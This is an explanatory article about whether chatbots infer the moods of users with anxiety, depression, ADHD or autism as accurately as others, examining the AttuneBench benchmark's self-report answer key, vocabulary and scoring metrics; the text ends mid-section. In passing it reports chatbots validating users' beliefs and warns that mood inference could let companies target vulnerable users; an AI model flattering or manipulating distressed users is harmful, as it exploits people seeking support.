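# Whether conversational AI tracks mood equally well for users with anxiety, depression, ADHD or autism

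## How chatbots infer mood, and why accuracy is compared between groups

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that produce text by predicting it. Many people talk to them about how they feel, and a good reply then depends partly on a reasonably accurate estimate of the person's mood and how it is changing. Researchers measure this accuracy by comparing a model's estimates with users' own reports. It is harder to determine whether the estimates are equally accurate for people with anxiety, depression, ADHD, autism or no diagnosis.

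In an invented exchange, a woman tells a chatbot she is excited about a second interview for a job she wants. The chatbot congratulates her and asks how she plans to prepare. She answers that the company now wants a twenty-minute presentation in front of six people, and adds, "I'll probably just cancel."

Her mood has shifted, though her second message doesn't name a feeling. The model has to detect the shift, identify the new feeling (nervous, perhaps scared) and estimate its strength, since a flutter of nerves and a dread that will lose her the job call for different replies. A chatbot can do this without a separate mood detector. It processes the whole conversation as text, and its training on a vast amount of human writing has linked certain situations and phrases to certain feelings, so an audience of six followed by a sudden wish to cancel makes it more likely to mention nerves. In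 ordinary use, the inference is only implicit in the reply, so a researcher who wants to score it has to ask the model which feeling it predicts and how strong that feeling is.

Text leaves out her voice, her face and the long pause before she typed. Her last sentence could come from someone who is frightened, has stopped caring about the job, or is making a dry joke.

### Describing and scoring a mood

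Psychologists use the word affect for what a person feels at a given time, including both moods and emotions. Two dimensions describe much of it. Valence is how pleasant the feeling is, and arousal is how activated the person is. Excitement and nervousness are both high in arousal, but excitement is pleasant and nervousness is unpleasant. The woman in the example has therefore moved far in valence but not very far in arousal. When she would say "nervous", a model's guess of "scared" is nearly right, but "proud" is plainly wrong.

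Researchers often take the feeling words from the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS), a questionnaire that the psychologists David Watson, Lee Anna Clark and Auke Tellegen published in 1988. It lists ten positive words, such as "interested" and "proud", and ten negative words, such as "upset" and "jittery", and the person rates how strongly they feel each one.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers run on many models to compare the results. It needs an answer key, which nobody disputes in arithmetic. For mood, the key is a record of what the user felt, based on somebody's report.

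*AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, May 2026), a benchmark from research teams at Thoughtful Lab and the company Pareto AI, collected 200 conversations that 11 adults in the United States held with chatbots on topics ranging from debt to making friends. The participants marked their own feelings, and 11 models from seven companies, including Anthropic's Opus 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, then predicted those marks. The models tracked feelings less well for the five participants who reported at least one diagnosis than for the six who reported none.

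### The four conditions, and alexithymia

Anxiety disorders involve fear or worry out of proportion to the threat. A person with one may return to the same worry repeatedly or report strong distress over something that sounds minor. Depression involves low mood or a loss of interest that lasts for weeks. It can also make people express less, so their messages on a terrible day may look much like those on an ordinary one. Attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) affects attention and impulse control. Some people with ADHD also have feelings that rise and pass quickly, so a mood may be over before their next message.

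Autism is a developmental condition that affects social communication and the handling of sensory input. An autistic person may feel something intensely but convey it in a way readers do not expect, such as by describing events exactly without using any emotion words. Alexithymia, a trait rather than one of these diagnoses, is difficulty identifying and describing one's own feelings. It is more common among autistic people than in the general population, though many autistic people do not have it. It makes mood harder to infer from conversation, and it also makes the self-reports used to check those inferences less reliable, because someone who cannot tell whether she is nervous or angry cannot reliably report which.

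These are all tendencies, and people with the same condition differ widely. *LLM Use for Mental Health* (2025), an analysis of social media posts, found that users with ADHD or autism wrote mostly about practical help, such as managing daily routines, while posts about depression and anxiety focused on emotional support. But *I use ChatGPT to humanize my words* (2026) describes some autistic users who use ChatGPT to regulate their emotions, and others who use it to translate their messages into a style that non-autistic readers expect.

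The conditions also overlap. Diel, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, studied 812 outpatients at a German psychotherapy clinic, who had an average of 1.89 diagnoses each. Several of the 20 people interviewed for *A Conditional Companion* (2026) had more than one diagnosis, such as depression together with anxiety and ADHD. A group labeled "anxiety" will usually include many people with depression, so its score does not reflect anxiety alone.

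### How many people use chatbots for support

Estimates of how many adults use chatbots for emotional support range from one in ten to more than six in ten, largely because surveys ask different questions and sample different groups. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 10% of US adults said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. According to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026), 20% of adults under 30 use them for emotional support, compared with 2% of those aged 65 and over.

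Surveys that word the question more broadly count more people as users. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026) reports a May 2026 survey in which 27% of US adults used AI for "social, emotional and personal purposes". The highest of these figures comes from a survey of 19,000 adults in 18 countries by the insurer AXA and the polling firm Ipsos, in which more than six in ten sought mental health advice from AI (Euronews, 2026).

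Young people's use of chatbots for mental health advice is growing. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, found that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked for such advice by November 2025. In their survey a year earlier, which used slightly different wording, the figure was 13.1%.

The share of people who seek comfort from chatbots can be larger than the share of conversations in which they do, because someone who seeks comfort once a month may ask about recipes and spreadsheets every day. Anthropic classed only 2.9% of conversations with Claude as affective, a figure that *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) cites.

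Data on people with a diagnosis are less complete. In the German clinic, 30.1% of patients had consulted a chatbot about their mental health. The share was 40% among patients with an anxiety diagnosis (54 of 134) and 30% among those with depression (182 of 604), calculated from Diel and colleagues' counts. Anxiety was still associated with chatbot use after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. In *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues surveyed 1,805 US adults under 50 from a commercial online panel, which is not a national sample. Of these, 35% used AI for mental health support at least weekly, and respondents with moderate to severe symptoms of depression or anxiety had 1.71 times the odds of doing so.

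It is less clear whether depression on its own is linked to heavier chatbot use. The German Foundation for Depression and Suicide Prevention's *One in three younger people with depression uses AI* reports that 56% of people with depression aged 16 to 39 discussed their condition with a chatbot. But 65% of everyone in that age range had at some point discussed their own mental health with one, so the survey gives no evidence that people with depression use them more. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cites two surveys of adults with any past or present mental health condition, which put use at 49% in the United States and 38% in the Netherlands.

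None of these figures is specific to ADHD or autism. The closest comes from The Decoder, which reports that 71% of children with special educational needs or health problems used chatbots, compared with 62% of their peers. That group is much broader than children with ADHD or autism, and the percentages cover chatbot use for any purpose.

### What an average can hide

Suppose that a model scores 0.31 at reading the moods of 80% of its users and 0.20 for the other 20%, on a scale where 1 is perfect. (The numbers are invented.) The average is

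0.8 × 0.31 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.288.

Someone who sees only the average of 0.288 will miss that the smaller group's score is about a third lower than the majority's 0.31, because the gap lowers the average by just 0.022. The average can even rise while the smaller group's score falls. If an update raises the majority's score to 0.33 and lowers the smaller group's to 0.15, the average rises to 0.294, and the developer records an improvement.

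Scoring each group separately fixes this, but it leaves open what "equally well" should mean. The simplest meaning is equal accuracy, where the guesses are equally close to what each group reported. But two groups can have equally accurate guesses and still differ in the direction of the errors. For example, a model's guesses about the strength of distress might be off by one point on a seven-point scale for everyone, but too high about as often as too low for one group and always too low for the other. A chatbot built on this model would tend to miss the moments when users in the second group need more care. If the guesses were always too high instead, the chatbot would respond to a user who is merely annoyed as if it were an emergency, and the user may stop confiding in it.

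Equal consequences are a third matter, because the same mistake can harm some users more than others. If the chatbot misses the interviewee's nerves, she gets slightly insensitive tips on slides. If "I'll probably just cancel" came from despair, missing it could matter far more. A correct reading can also lead to a bad outcome. *LLM Use for Mental Health* suggests that for anxious users the constant availability of a calming reply can feed compulsive reassurance-seeking, so a chatbot could recognise the anxiety perfectly and still make it worse. A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2026) criticises chatbots for validating a user's beliefs along with the feelings, where a skilled therapist would accept the feeling and gently question the belief. PsyPost's *Disclosing autism to AI chatbots prompts overly cautious stereotypical advice* describes research in which chatbots changed their advice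 once users said they were autistic. A mood score would not detect that problem, because it lay in how the model used a fact about the user.

### Reasons for and against wanting accurate inference

Developers use benchmark scores to choose between versions of a model and decide what to work on next, so they can easily leave a weakness unaddressed if no score reveals it. Pareto's *Introducing AttuneBench* presents the benchmark as a way for AI companies to find gaps and work towards closing them. In the research paper, Lubrano and colleagues say they did not design AttuneBench to validate models for clinical work, and they ask developers not to train on its data. A group score from it is a reason to examine a model more closely, but is not nearly enough to certify the model as safe.

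Pareto also argues that misreadings could carry the most risk for users with mental health conditions, which is plausible, though the evidence is indirect. Of the 197 chatbot users in the German clinic who answered a question about personal crises, 121 had turned to a chatbot during one, and 82 of those 121 found it unhelpful. In the survey by the German Foundation for Depression and Suicide Prevention, 85% of users with depression called their conversations helpful, yet 53% reported more thoughts of self-harm or suicide afterwards. Neither survey shows whether misread moods contributed, since bad advice or a crisis that was already getting worse would produce the same answers. In a benchmark reported by GeekWire, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, by now an old model, did better on high-risk scenarios than on subtler signals. This suggests that chatbots may be more likely to miss distress in a short,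 flat message from someone who is barely coping than in an explicit statement of intent.

But better mood inference could also aid surveillance and manipulation. An employer or insurer with access to chat logs could sort people by their state of mind, and a company could time a sales pitch for when a user's mood is lowest. These logs are unusually private. Among Americans who use AI for social, emotional and personal purposes, 39% have told it things they would not tell other people, according to the Imagining the Digital Future Center. McBain and colleagues found that 63.3% of the young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody about it.

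An experiment with adolescents suggests how a company might profit from knowing its users' moods. In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) had 284 pairs of parents and children aged 11 to 15 read two short chats about the same problem at school. In one, the chatbot was warm and promised to be there for the student. In the other, it was kind but pointed out that an AI has no feelings. The children rated the warm version higher for trust (3.95 against 3.64 out of 5) and emotional closeness (3.62 against 2.83), and those who preferred it reported more stress and anxiety than the other children. The participants only read transcripts, and no chatbot inferred anyone's mood. But a company whose model could tell who was stressed would know which users to address warmly to keep them talking.

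People with a diagnosis have more to gain and more to lose from accurate mood tracking. Closing an accuracy gap could improve the support they get, but it would also make their low moments easier for others to detect. Leaving the gap open would protect them poorly, though, since an insurer that acts on a wrong guess about someone's mood can do as much damage as one that acts on a right guess.

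## Deciding what the user felt

AttuneBench used users' own reports of what they felt as the correct answers. A researcher could instead ask outsiders to judge the user's feelings from the conversation, or have a clinician interview the user. These sources often disagree, so the choice between them can change which users a model seems to misread.

Researchers can ask the user, since nobody else has direct access to the feeling. Outside judges are cheap to recruit, and several can judge the same conversation, so a researcher can check how far they agree. Clinicians are trained and can ask a follow-up question when an answer is vague. But a user may lack the words for a feeling, a judge may miss one that the user hides, and a clinician usually assesses the past few weeks rather than the past few minutes. Some of these problems are more likely with depression, and others with autism or ADHD.

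### How AttuneBench collected its answer key

Each AttuneBench session began with the PANAS, in which participants rated how well all 20 words described their current mood, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). They then received a random topic from a list of 50 that included debt, siblings, sleep and breakups, and could ask for a different one if it distressed them. The interface connected them to one of eight chatbots but did not show which one.

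They talked for at least five exchanges. Whenever their feelings changed or were strong, they could add a mood-shift tag, which was a PANAS word with an intensity from 1 to 7. The woman with the job interview might have tagged her first message "excited, 5" and her second "nervous, 6". Tags were optional, and a turn could have several.

Afterwards the participants filled in the PANAS again and answered questions about the whole conversation, including how clear their emotions had been. Then, for every turn, they reviewed and corrected their tags, answered at least ten yes-or-no questions about the chatbot's reply, wrote the reply they would have liked, and compared three versions of it. Lubrano and colleagues allowed 30 to 90 minutes for all this, in one sitting. Each extra turn added to the work, and 162 of the 200 conversations stopped at six turns or fewer.

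The main advantage of this procedure is that people reported their feelings within minutes of having them, but the tags are still an imperfect record. A turn without a tag is hard to interpret, because the participant's feelings may not have changed, she may have been too absorbed in the conversation to remember to tag, or no word on the list may have fitted. People can add what they forgot during the review, but by then they are relying on memory, and rereading the chatbot's replies may influence what they report. For example, someone who rereads "that sounds frightening" may decide that she was scared.

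Lubrano and colleagues also asked participants to talk about real experiences rather than play a role. Some still described past events as if they were happening now, which makes it unclear whether a tag of "upset" records how the person felt while typing or how they felt at the time of the event.

### Feelings with no word on the list

The positive PANAS words are interested, excited, strong, enthusiastic, proud, alert, inspired, determined, attentive and active. The negative ones are distressed, upset, guilty, scared, hostile, irritable, ashamed, nervous, jittery and afraid. Most of these words describe high arousal. The list omits "sad", "lonely", "calm", "tired", "bored" and "hopeless", most of which describe low arousal.

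The tags suit an anxious user fairly well, since they include "nervous", "jittery", "scared" and "afraid". A depressed user who feels flat and alone has a harder time. He can pick "upset" or "distressed", which suggest more agitation than he feels, pick "guilty" or "ashamed" if they apply, or leave the turn blank. The questionnaires before and after the conversation serve him better, because he can report a loss of interest by giving "interested" and "enthusiastic" low ratings, whereas it is awkward to record the absence of a feeling with a tag.

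The model has to answer in the same 20 words. Even if it correctly infers that he is sad, it must still guess which substitute he chose, and it misses the exact word if it predicts "distressed" where he tagged "upset". The lack of a "calm" tag is a problem for anxious users too. When a chatbot calms someone who is panicking, the improvement appears only as lower ratings for words like "nervous" at the end.

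People who can choose their own words often choose ones that the PANAS lacks. In *Language or rating scales based classifications of emotions*, Sikström, Nicolai and colleagues (2024) had 116 people write a few sentences about a recent period of depression, anxiety, satisfaction or harmony without naming the state. Another 232 people each read one of these texts and described the writer's emotional state in five words. "Sad" was typical of depression, "anxious", "worried" and "nervous" of anxiety, and "calm" and "peaceful" of harmony; of these words, the PANAS includes only "nervous".

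The readers also filled in four standard questionnaires on the writer's behalf. A statistical model identified the right state 62% of the time from the readers' five words, but only 33% of the time from their questionnaire ratings, when guessing would give 25%. From the ratings, it got none of the anxiety stories right. The comparison is somewhat unfair to questionnaires, because these four ask about symptoms and satisfaction with life, which makes them an odd choice for describing a five-sentence story. The PANAS would not necessarily do as badly, but the result is a good reason to let people use their own words.

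Lubrano and colleagues suggest that the PANAS is less suited to how participants with anxiety, depression, autism or ADHD express their feelings. They did not test this by offering another vocabulary. Based on the PANAS words alone, the suggestion is more convincing for depression than for anxiety.

### Users who struggle to report a feeling

A longer list helps only people who can tell which word applies, and people with alexithymia often cannot. Sikström and colleagues divided their writers at the midpoint of an alexithymia questionnaire. The model identified the state correctly in 68% of texts by the lower-scoring half and 55% of texts by the higher-scoring half, a barely significant difference (p = 0.04). Readers with high alexithymia scores did about as well as other readers, so the difficulty seems to lie in expressing one's own feelings rather than recognising other people's. The writers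 came from the general population, so a "high" score often means only above average.

So when a model scores low for a user with alexithymia, the score alone doesn't show whether the conversation contained too few clues to the user's feelings or the tags were wrong.

Autism and ADHD can interfere with self-report in other ways. In *Chasing Shadows*, Rudberg Selin, Unéus and Knudsen (2026) studied masking, which means suppressing or changing one's behaviour to fit in. They worked with six people with autism, ADHD or both, three of whom then tracked their own behaviour for one or two weeks. Turning ambiguous experiences into numbers led participants to overthink, and keeping up the routine took mental energy that they didn't always have. The researchers, who have ADHD and autism themselves, also cite earlier evidence that imprecise answer options can be a barrier for autistic adults. AttuneBench's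 scale has several such options, since a participant must decide whether she is "somewhat", "moderately" or "quite a bit" nervous.

*Chasing Shadows* studied so few people, and focused on masking, so it can't show how common these problems are when people report moods, but it does suggest what to check. Someone with ADHD may forget an optional tag, so the number of tagged turns could differ between groups even if their moods change equally often. An autistic participant may know that something has changed but be unable to rate it honestly with a number.

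### What outside judges can recover

Because self-reports have so many weaknesses, researchers might instead ask other people to judge what a user felt. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested how closely such judgments match the writer's own. They asked 123 American social media users to submit posts from the past year, 729 in all, and to select every emotion they had expressed from a list of 27, or "neutral". Six other people and five LLMs then judged each post. Three of the six people shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of these.

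The measure was macro F1, which scores the overlap between two sets of labels from 0 to 1 and gives rare emotions as much weight as common ones. All the scores were low, but the LLMs did best, with 0.40, against 0.32 for the demographically similar judges and 0.28 for the dissimilar ones. Much of the LLMs' lead came from finding more of the emotions that the authors had selected. They found 50%, while the similar judges found 29% and the dissimilar ones 24%. The labels the LLMs chose were right about as often as the human judges' labels.

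Telling the models the author's age, gender and race led to a small but statistically significant improvement, though the typical post scored the same as before.

The posts themselves explain many of the misses. Judges did very well when an author wrote "happy" or "thank you", but badly with an author who introduced a pet dove in two short sentences and labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism. Some authors chose "neutral" for posts that sounded emotional. Li and colleagues suspected a few labels were careless, but kept them because no outsider can verify what an author felt. The labels may also differ from what authors felt at the time, because authors labelled the emotions they believed a post expressed, sometimes months after writing it.

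These were models like GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now well out of date. Newer studies don't repeat the experiment exactly, but their results are consistent with it. Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Fluent but Unfeeling*, found that LLMs still struggle to match the emotions people disclose about themselves. Labat, Demeester and Hoste (2025), in *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz*, studied written customer service chats in which 179 people believed they were talking to a machine. The participants' own labels differed notably from those of outside annotators, and the two agreed best on neutral messages, gratitude and anger.

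*What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) used recorded speech and included a newer model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, which worked from transcripts. Its estimates agreed with speakers' own ratings at 0.34 for valence and 0.04 for arousal, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Much of the evidence for arousal is in the voice, which is missing from both transcripts and typed conversations. Agreement on valence rose to 0.8 in the monologues with the most personal significance for the speaker. That is encouraging for emotional conversations, though the ratings of significance also came from gpt-oss-20B.

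The speakers in these monologues rated themselves straight afterwards, and their valence ratings agreed with outside judges' ratings at only about 0.3. In a second dataset, actors rated their feelings after watching recordings of themselves, and agreement was 0.78. El-Tawil and colleagues think the timing is a likely reason, although acted emotion is probably easier to read anyway. If they are right, people who review their own behaviour start to judge it as an outsider would. AttuneBench participants who corrected their tags while rereading the transcript may have done the same, which would make the tags easier to predict but less accurate about what they felt at the time.

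Scoring a model against outside judges' labels can also make it look more accurate than it is. In *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (2026), a model that interprets images described the emotions of people working with a robot. Its descriptions averaged 0.860 similarity to those of human observers in one study, but only 0.693 to participants' own reports in another. Faulty memory may account for part of the difference, because participants reported their feelings only after the task. But the observers and the model also relied on the same visible cues, so they could easily make the same mistakes. With text, a judge and a model might both mistake a depressed user's flat message for a calm one, or miss the distress of an autistic user who is masking, and the model would then be scored as correct.

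GPT-5.5, the best model in AttuneBench, averaged an Emotion F1 of 0.141 when predicting participants' tags across all 200 conversations. In a small pilot, three outside annotators also scored below 0.2 (0.168 to 0.192) on seven of those conversations. Lubrano and colleagues conclude that people outperform the models here, but the seven conversations may have been easier than most. They do not give the models' emotion scores on those seven alone, so the comparison remains open.

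The annotators seem to have agreed with one another more than with the participants. On an average turn, two annotators shared 22.5% of all the words that either had chosen. This measure is stricter than F1, but the score was still higher than every annotator's F1 against the participants' tags, though how the scoring handled untagged turns could affect the comparison. Agreement between annotators is therefore weak evidence that they have identified what the user felt.

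The pilot also included an unplanned test of how consistent users are with themselves. One annotator, who had held 41 of the 200 conversations, had been the participant in one of the seven used in the pilot, and he re-rated it weeks later. He gave the same answer about how clear his emotions had been, but a different one about how well the chatbot had met his needs. On the yes-or-no questions about how he wanted the chatbot to behave, he matched about 80% of his earlier answers, compared with 73% of other participants' answers. Lubrano and colleagues give no such figure for his emotion tags. He reported no diagnosis, so his case can't show whether people with a diagnosis are less consistent.

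### Clinicians and the problem of a shared interview

Clinicians might do better where self-report fails. *Deep learning for detecting depression in individuals with and without alexithymia* (Lam, Xian and colleagues, 2026) studied 299 Cantonese-speaking adults, 194 of whom had a history of major depression. A psychiatrist interviewed each participant with the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale and used the score to decide whether the person was currently depressed. Participants also completed a seven-item self-report depression scale, and the study tested how well it matched the psychiatrist's verdict in people with and without alexithymia.

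The result is an AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen depressed person scores higher on the test than a randomly chosen non-depressed person, with ties counting as half. A perfect test has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5. An AUC below 0.5 means that the test tends to give the non-depressed person the higher score.

The self-report scale had an AUC of 0.78 for the 108 people without alexithymia and 0.35 for the 50 with it. The psychiatrist considered 35 of these 50 depressed and 15 not. When each depressed person is paired with each non-depressed person, the depressed person had the higher self-report score in only about 184 of the 525 pairs. A researcher who compared only the totals would have missed this problem, because the scale classed 39 of the 50 as depressed, close to the psychiatrist's 35.

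The figure of 0.35 is imprecise, since it depends on only 15 non-depressed people, and 85 participants had no alexithymia score. The two scales also differ in that the psychiatrist's includes sleep, appetite and fatigue, which a person may report accurately without being able to name a feeling, while the self-report scale is mostly about thoughts and feelings. Even so, the fall from 0.78 to 0.35 is large, and it is a strong reason for caution about treating self-reports as the correct answer for people with alexithymia.

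Lam and colleagues also trained eight BERT-type language models to classify transcripts of the interviews. These models are much smaller than the ones behind current chatbots. Their AUCs ranged from 0.79 to 0.96 in the group with alexithymia. This may not mean that a language model can detect depression in people who cannot report it themselves.

But the classifiers used transcripts of the same interviews that produced the psychiatrist's scores. If a patient said that he slept badly and felt worthless, his answer raised the score and also appeared in the transcript. This overlap, which psychologists call criterion contamination, makes the predictions agree with the scores more than they otherwise would. Lam and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and recommend tests on other kinds of conversation.

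*"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated* (Li, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 110 people recruited at a university that shows how much difference the overlap can make. The researchers recorded two interviews with each person, one about their life history and one about symptoms of depression. GPT-4 Turbo then used each interview to estimate how many symptoms the person had. Its estimates from the symptom interview correlated at 0.90 with the interviewers' count, where 1 would be a perfect match, compared with 0.57 for the life-history interview. When the researchers compared the estimates with a separate self-report questionnaire instead, the correlations were similar, at 0.53 for the symptom interview and 0.55 for the life-history interview.

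A correlation of 0.57 from a conversation about someone's life is still impressive. It suggests that language models can pick up signs of depression without asking about symptoms, but also that AUCs as high as 0.96 would probably fall if the conversation were different. The objection undermines the comparison between the self-report scale and the classifiers, because only the classifiers had access to the psychiatrist's evidence. It doesn't affect the self-report result itself, since the participants filled in that scale separately.

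A clinician's rating can't replace mood-shift tags because it can establish that someone has been depressed lately, but not that she went from excited to nervous between two messages. It also depends heavily on what the patient says. Clinicians score 14 of the 17 items on the Hamilton scale by questioning the patient, so a person who masks well may mislead them too. Their ratings are more useful for checking participants' self-reported diagnoses, which AttuneBench did not verify, and the general level of distress reported in questionnaires.

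### Building a more reliable key

A low emotion score can have at least three causes. The model may have misread the user, the user's report may not match what she felt, or the list may have had no word for her feeling. AttuneBench's data cannot fully separate these causes, but a few additions to the procedure would help distinguish them.

The simplest check is to have participants tag a handful of turns again at the end of the session, and a few whole conversations again some weeks later. The overlap between their two sets of tags would show roughly how high a model could reasonably score. If one group reproduces its own tags much less often than another, lower model scores for that group would be unsurprising. The early repeat matters because after several weeks a mismatch may only mean that the person has forgotten. Keeping the live tags separate from the corrected ones would also show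 how much the review changes them.

To deal with the vocabulary, designers can let participants describe a feeling in their own words before choosing from a list, and add an option for "none of these fits". The share of turns on which a group picks that option would measure how well the list fits that group. Free text is harder to categorize, because someone must decide whether "meh" and "a bit empty" are the same feeling. For the benchmark *Emotion Transcription in Conversation* (2026), people described their emotions in free text and annotators sorted the descriptions into categories. The annotators' agreement was 0.56 for surprise but only 0.23 for disgust, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

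AttuneBench screened its participants for autistic traits, ADHD, depression and anxiety, but not for alexithymia (difficulty naming feelings), so nobody can tell whether its low scores are due to a diagnosis or to alexithymia, which some of those participants may share. The usual alexithymia questionnaires have 20 to 24 items and would take each participant a few minutes, but they rely on self-report, which is a weakness when testing people who have trouble describing themselves. Lam and colleagues recommend a structured interview as a more rigorous alternative.

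Outside judges are also useful as a comparison for the model, but not as the source of correct answers. If careful readers predict a group's tags much better than the model does, the model missed evidence in the conversations. If they do as badly as the model, the tags may be inaccurate, or the users may not have expressed the feeling in what they wrote.

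## Scoring predicted emotions and their intensity

Researchers can run any model through the same conversations and check its predictions against the participants' tags. AttuneBench has several scores for this, and how they are calculated can affect how well a model seems to track a particular group.

### Running a model through a conversation

The model under test receives the transcript of a conversation that a participant had earlier with another chatbot. The transcript is provided one turn at a time, without later turns or the participant's annotations.

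At each turn, the tested model drafts its own reply before seeing the one the participant received, and another model, Mistral Large, grades the draft. The tested model then predicts the participant's mood-shift tags and their intensities. Next, it predicts the participant's yes-or-no answers about what the chatbot's reply did and what the participant wanted it to do. It then ranks three versions of the reply in the order it expects the participant to prefer them. After the last turn, it also predicts the participant's final PANAS ratings and answers about the whole conversation.

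The participants had one advantage over the model, since they corrected their tags after the conversation ended. Someone who felt vaguely uneasy in turn 2, and worked out by turn 5 that she was scared, could change the tag for turn 2 to "scared". The model had to predict that tag from the first two turns alone. This probably matters most for people who need time to identify what they feel.

Lubrano and colleagues also had models write out their reasoning on 50 conversations, and on 25 they gave the models the participant's starting mood and psychological profile, including the screening scores. Ten of the 11 models had a lower overall score when they wrote out their reasoning. Six scored higher with the added background, but by at most 1.14 points out of 100. Scores on these 25 or 50 conversations were compared with scores on all 200, so the differences may only reflect how hard the selected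 conversations were. Running the same conversations with and without the background would better test whether it helps.

### Exact matches: Emotion F1

Emotion F1 measures the overlap between the words that the model predicts for a turn and the words that the participant tagged:

F1 = 2 × matching words / (predicted words + tagged words).

Suppose the woman with the job interview tags her second message "nervous" and "upset", and the model predicts "nervous", "scared" and "determined". One word matches, so F1 = 2 × 1 / (3 + 2) = 0.4.

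F1 balances precision, the share of predicted words that are right (one of three), against recall, the share of tagged words that the model predicted (one of two). A model can't score well just by naming more feelings. If it listed all 20 PANAS words, its recall would be perfect, but its F1 for this turn would be only 2 × 2 / (20 + 2) = 0.18.

AttuneBench computes F1 for each turn, then averages the scores within each conversation and across conversations. Ten of the 11 models scored between 0.133 and 0.141, too close to rank, and Qwen 2.5 72B scored 0.106. Every model's recall was higher than its F1, which suggests the models tended to predict more words than the participants had tagged.

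F1 penalizes all wrong words equally, so in the example "scared" lowers the score as much as "determined", even though "scared" is close to correct and "determined" is a poor reading of someone who wants to cancel.

### Partial credit: Emotion VA

Emotion VA gives some credit for near misses. It places each word on a plane with valence on one axis and arousal on the other, and the closer two words are, the more credit the model gets for predicting one when the participant tagged the other. The similarity of two words is

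1 − distance between them / largest distance between any two PANAS words.

The coordinates below are invented for illustration, on scales from 0 to 10.

| Word | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|
| nervous | 3 | 7 |
| upset | 3 | 5.4 |
| scared | 1.8 | 7 |
| determined | 9 | 7 |

If the largest distance between any two of the 20 words is 8, and "scared" and "nervous" are 1.2 apart, their similarity is 1 − 1.2/8 = 0.85. "Scared" and "upset" are 2 apart, so their similarity is 0.75. "Determined" and "nervous" are 6 apart, so their similarity is 0.25.

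Lubrano and colleagues don't explain how they combine these similarities into one score for the turn. One reasonable method is to pair each tagged word with a different predicted word so that the total similarity is as high as possible, then use that total in the F1 formula instead of the number of matches. Here "nervous" pairs with "nervous" (1) and "upset" with "scared" (0.75), so the score is 2 × 1.75 / (3 + 2) = 0.70, up from 0.4.

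Another method gives each tagged word the credit of its closest prediction, even if two tagged words share one. "Upset" would then get 0.80 from "nervous", the average would be 0.90, and the model would lose nothing for "determined". AttuneBench's results fit this method poorly. Mistral Large had the highest recall, with 24.9% of the participants' tags, but the lowest Emotion VA, at 0.227, compared with a high of 0.278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. That would be surprising if extra words did not lower the score.

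The real coordinates come from the NRC VAD Lexicon, which contains human ratings for 20,000 English words. Its creator, Saif Mohammad, describes valence and arousal as largely independent dimensions of meaning. The lexicon also rates dominance, which is roughly how much control a word implies, but AttuneBench leaves this out, which probably makes some serious mistakes look small. Fear and anger are both unpleasant and high in arousal, so a model that predicts "hostile" for a frightened user may get a lot of credit, even though a reply suited to an angry person could make a frightened one feel worse.

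### How strong the feeling was

A model can predict the right emotion but the wrong intensity. If the woman tags "nervous" at 6 and the model predicts "nervous" at 3, the word counts as a full match in Emotion F1, even though the predicted intensity is three points too low.

The intensity error is the average size of this difference, from 0 for perfect predictions to 6. In AttuneBench it ranged from 1.26 to 1.44 points, and the models ranked differently on intensity than on the emotion words.

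| Model | Emotion F1 | Emotion VA | Intensity error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.133 | 0.278 | 1.26 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.106 | 0.257 | 1.32 |
| Mistral Large | 0.137 | 0.227 | 1.41 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.141 | 0.261 | 1.44 |

GPT-5.5 had the highest Emotion F1 of the 11 models but also the highest intensity error. Qwen was the weakest at predicting the right emotion words but had the third-lowest intensity error.

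These errors seem to cover only the words that both the model and the participant chose, since other words would not have two intensities to compare. The models found between 16% and 25% of the tags, so each model's errors are based on a different minority of them. A model that identifies only obvious feelings might have lower errors because the intensity of those feelings is easier to estimate.

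It is also unclear whether an error of 1.3 is good. On the project's *Analysis* page, the average intensity of the participants' tags is close to 4 for most turns. A program that always answered "4" would be off by an average of 1.71 points if participants used all seven levels equally often, but by only 0.67 if they used just 3, 4 and 5 equally often. Without knowing the actual error of this constant guess, readers can't tell how much the models inferred from the conversations.

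### Mood at the end of the conversation

Tags describe single turns. To score predictions of the participant's mood at the end, AttuneBench compares the model's predicted PANAS ratings with the real ones and adjusts the error for the model's overall bias. If a model rates every feeling about a point too high in every conversation, the adjustment removes that excess, so the score reflects how well the model distinguishes one conversation from another.

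In *Computational Cultural Understanding Program Evaluation Plan for Eval3*, Tong, Fiscus and colleagues (2024) describe how they score software that tracks emotion in conversations. Before scoring, they convert both the predicted and the reference ratings of valence and arousal to z-scores, which show how many standard deviations each rating is above or below the average.

The adjustment makes sense for comparing models, but it can hide a difference between groups of users. Suppose that a model's ratings of distress are exactly right for users without depression and one point too high for an equally large group with depression. Its average bias is half a point. Subtracting this from every rating makes the ratings half a point too low for users without depression and half a point too high for those with it, so the average error is now the same size in both groups. Lubrano and colleagues don't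 give the formula for their adjustment, but a comparison between groups should also include the unadjusted errors.

### The Composite

AttuneBench combines most of its scores into a single number from 0 to 100:

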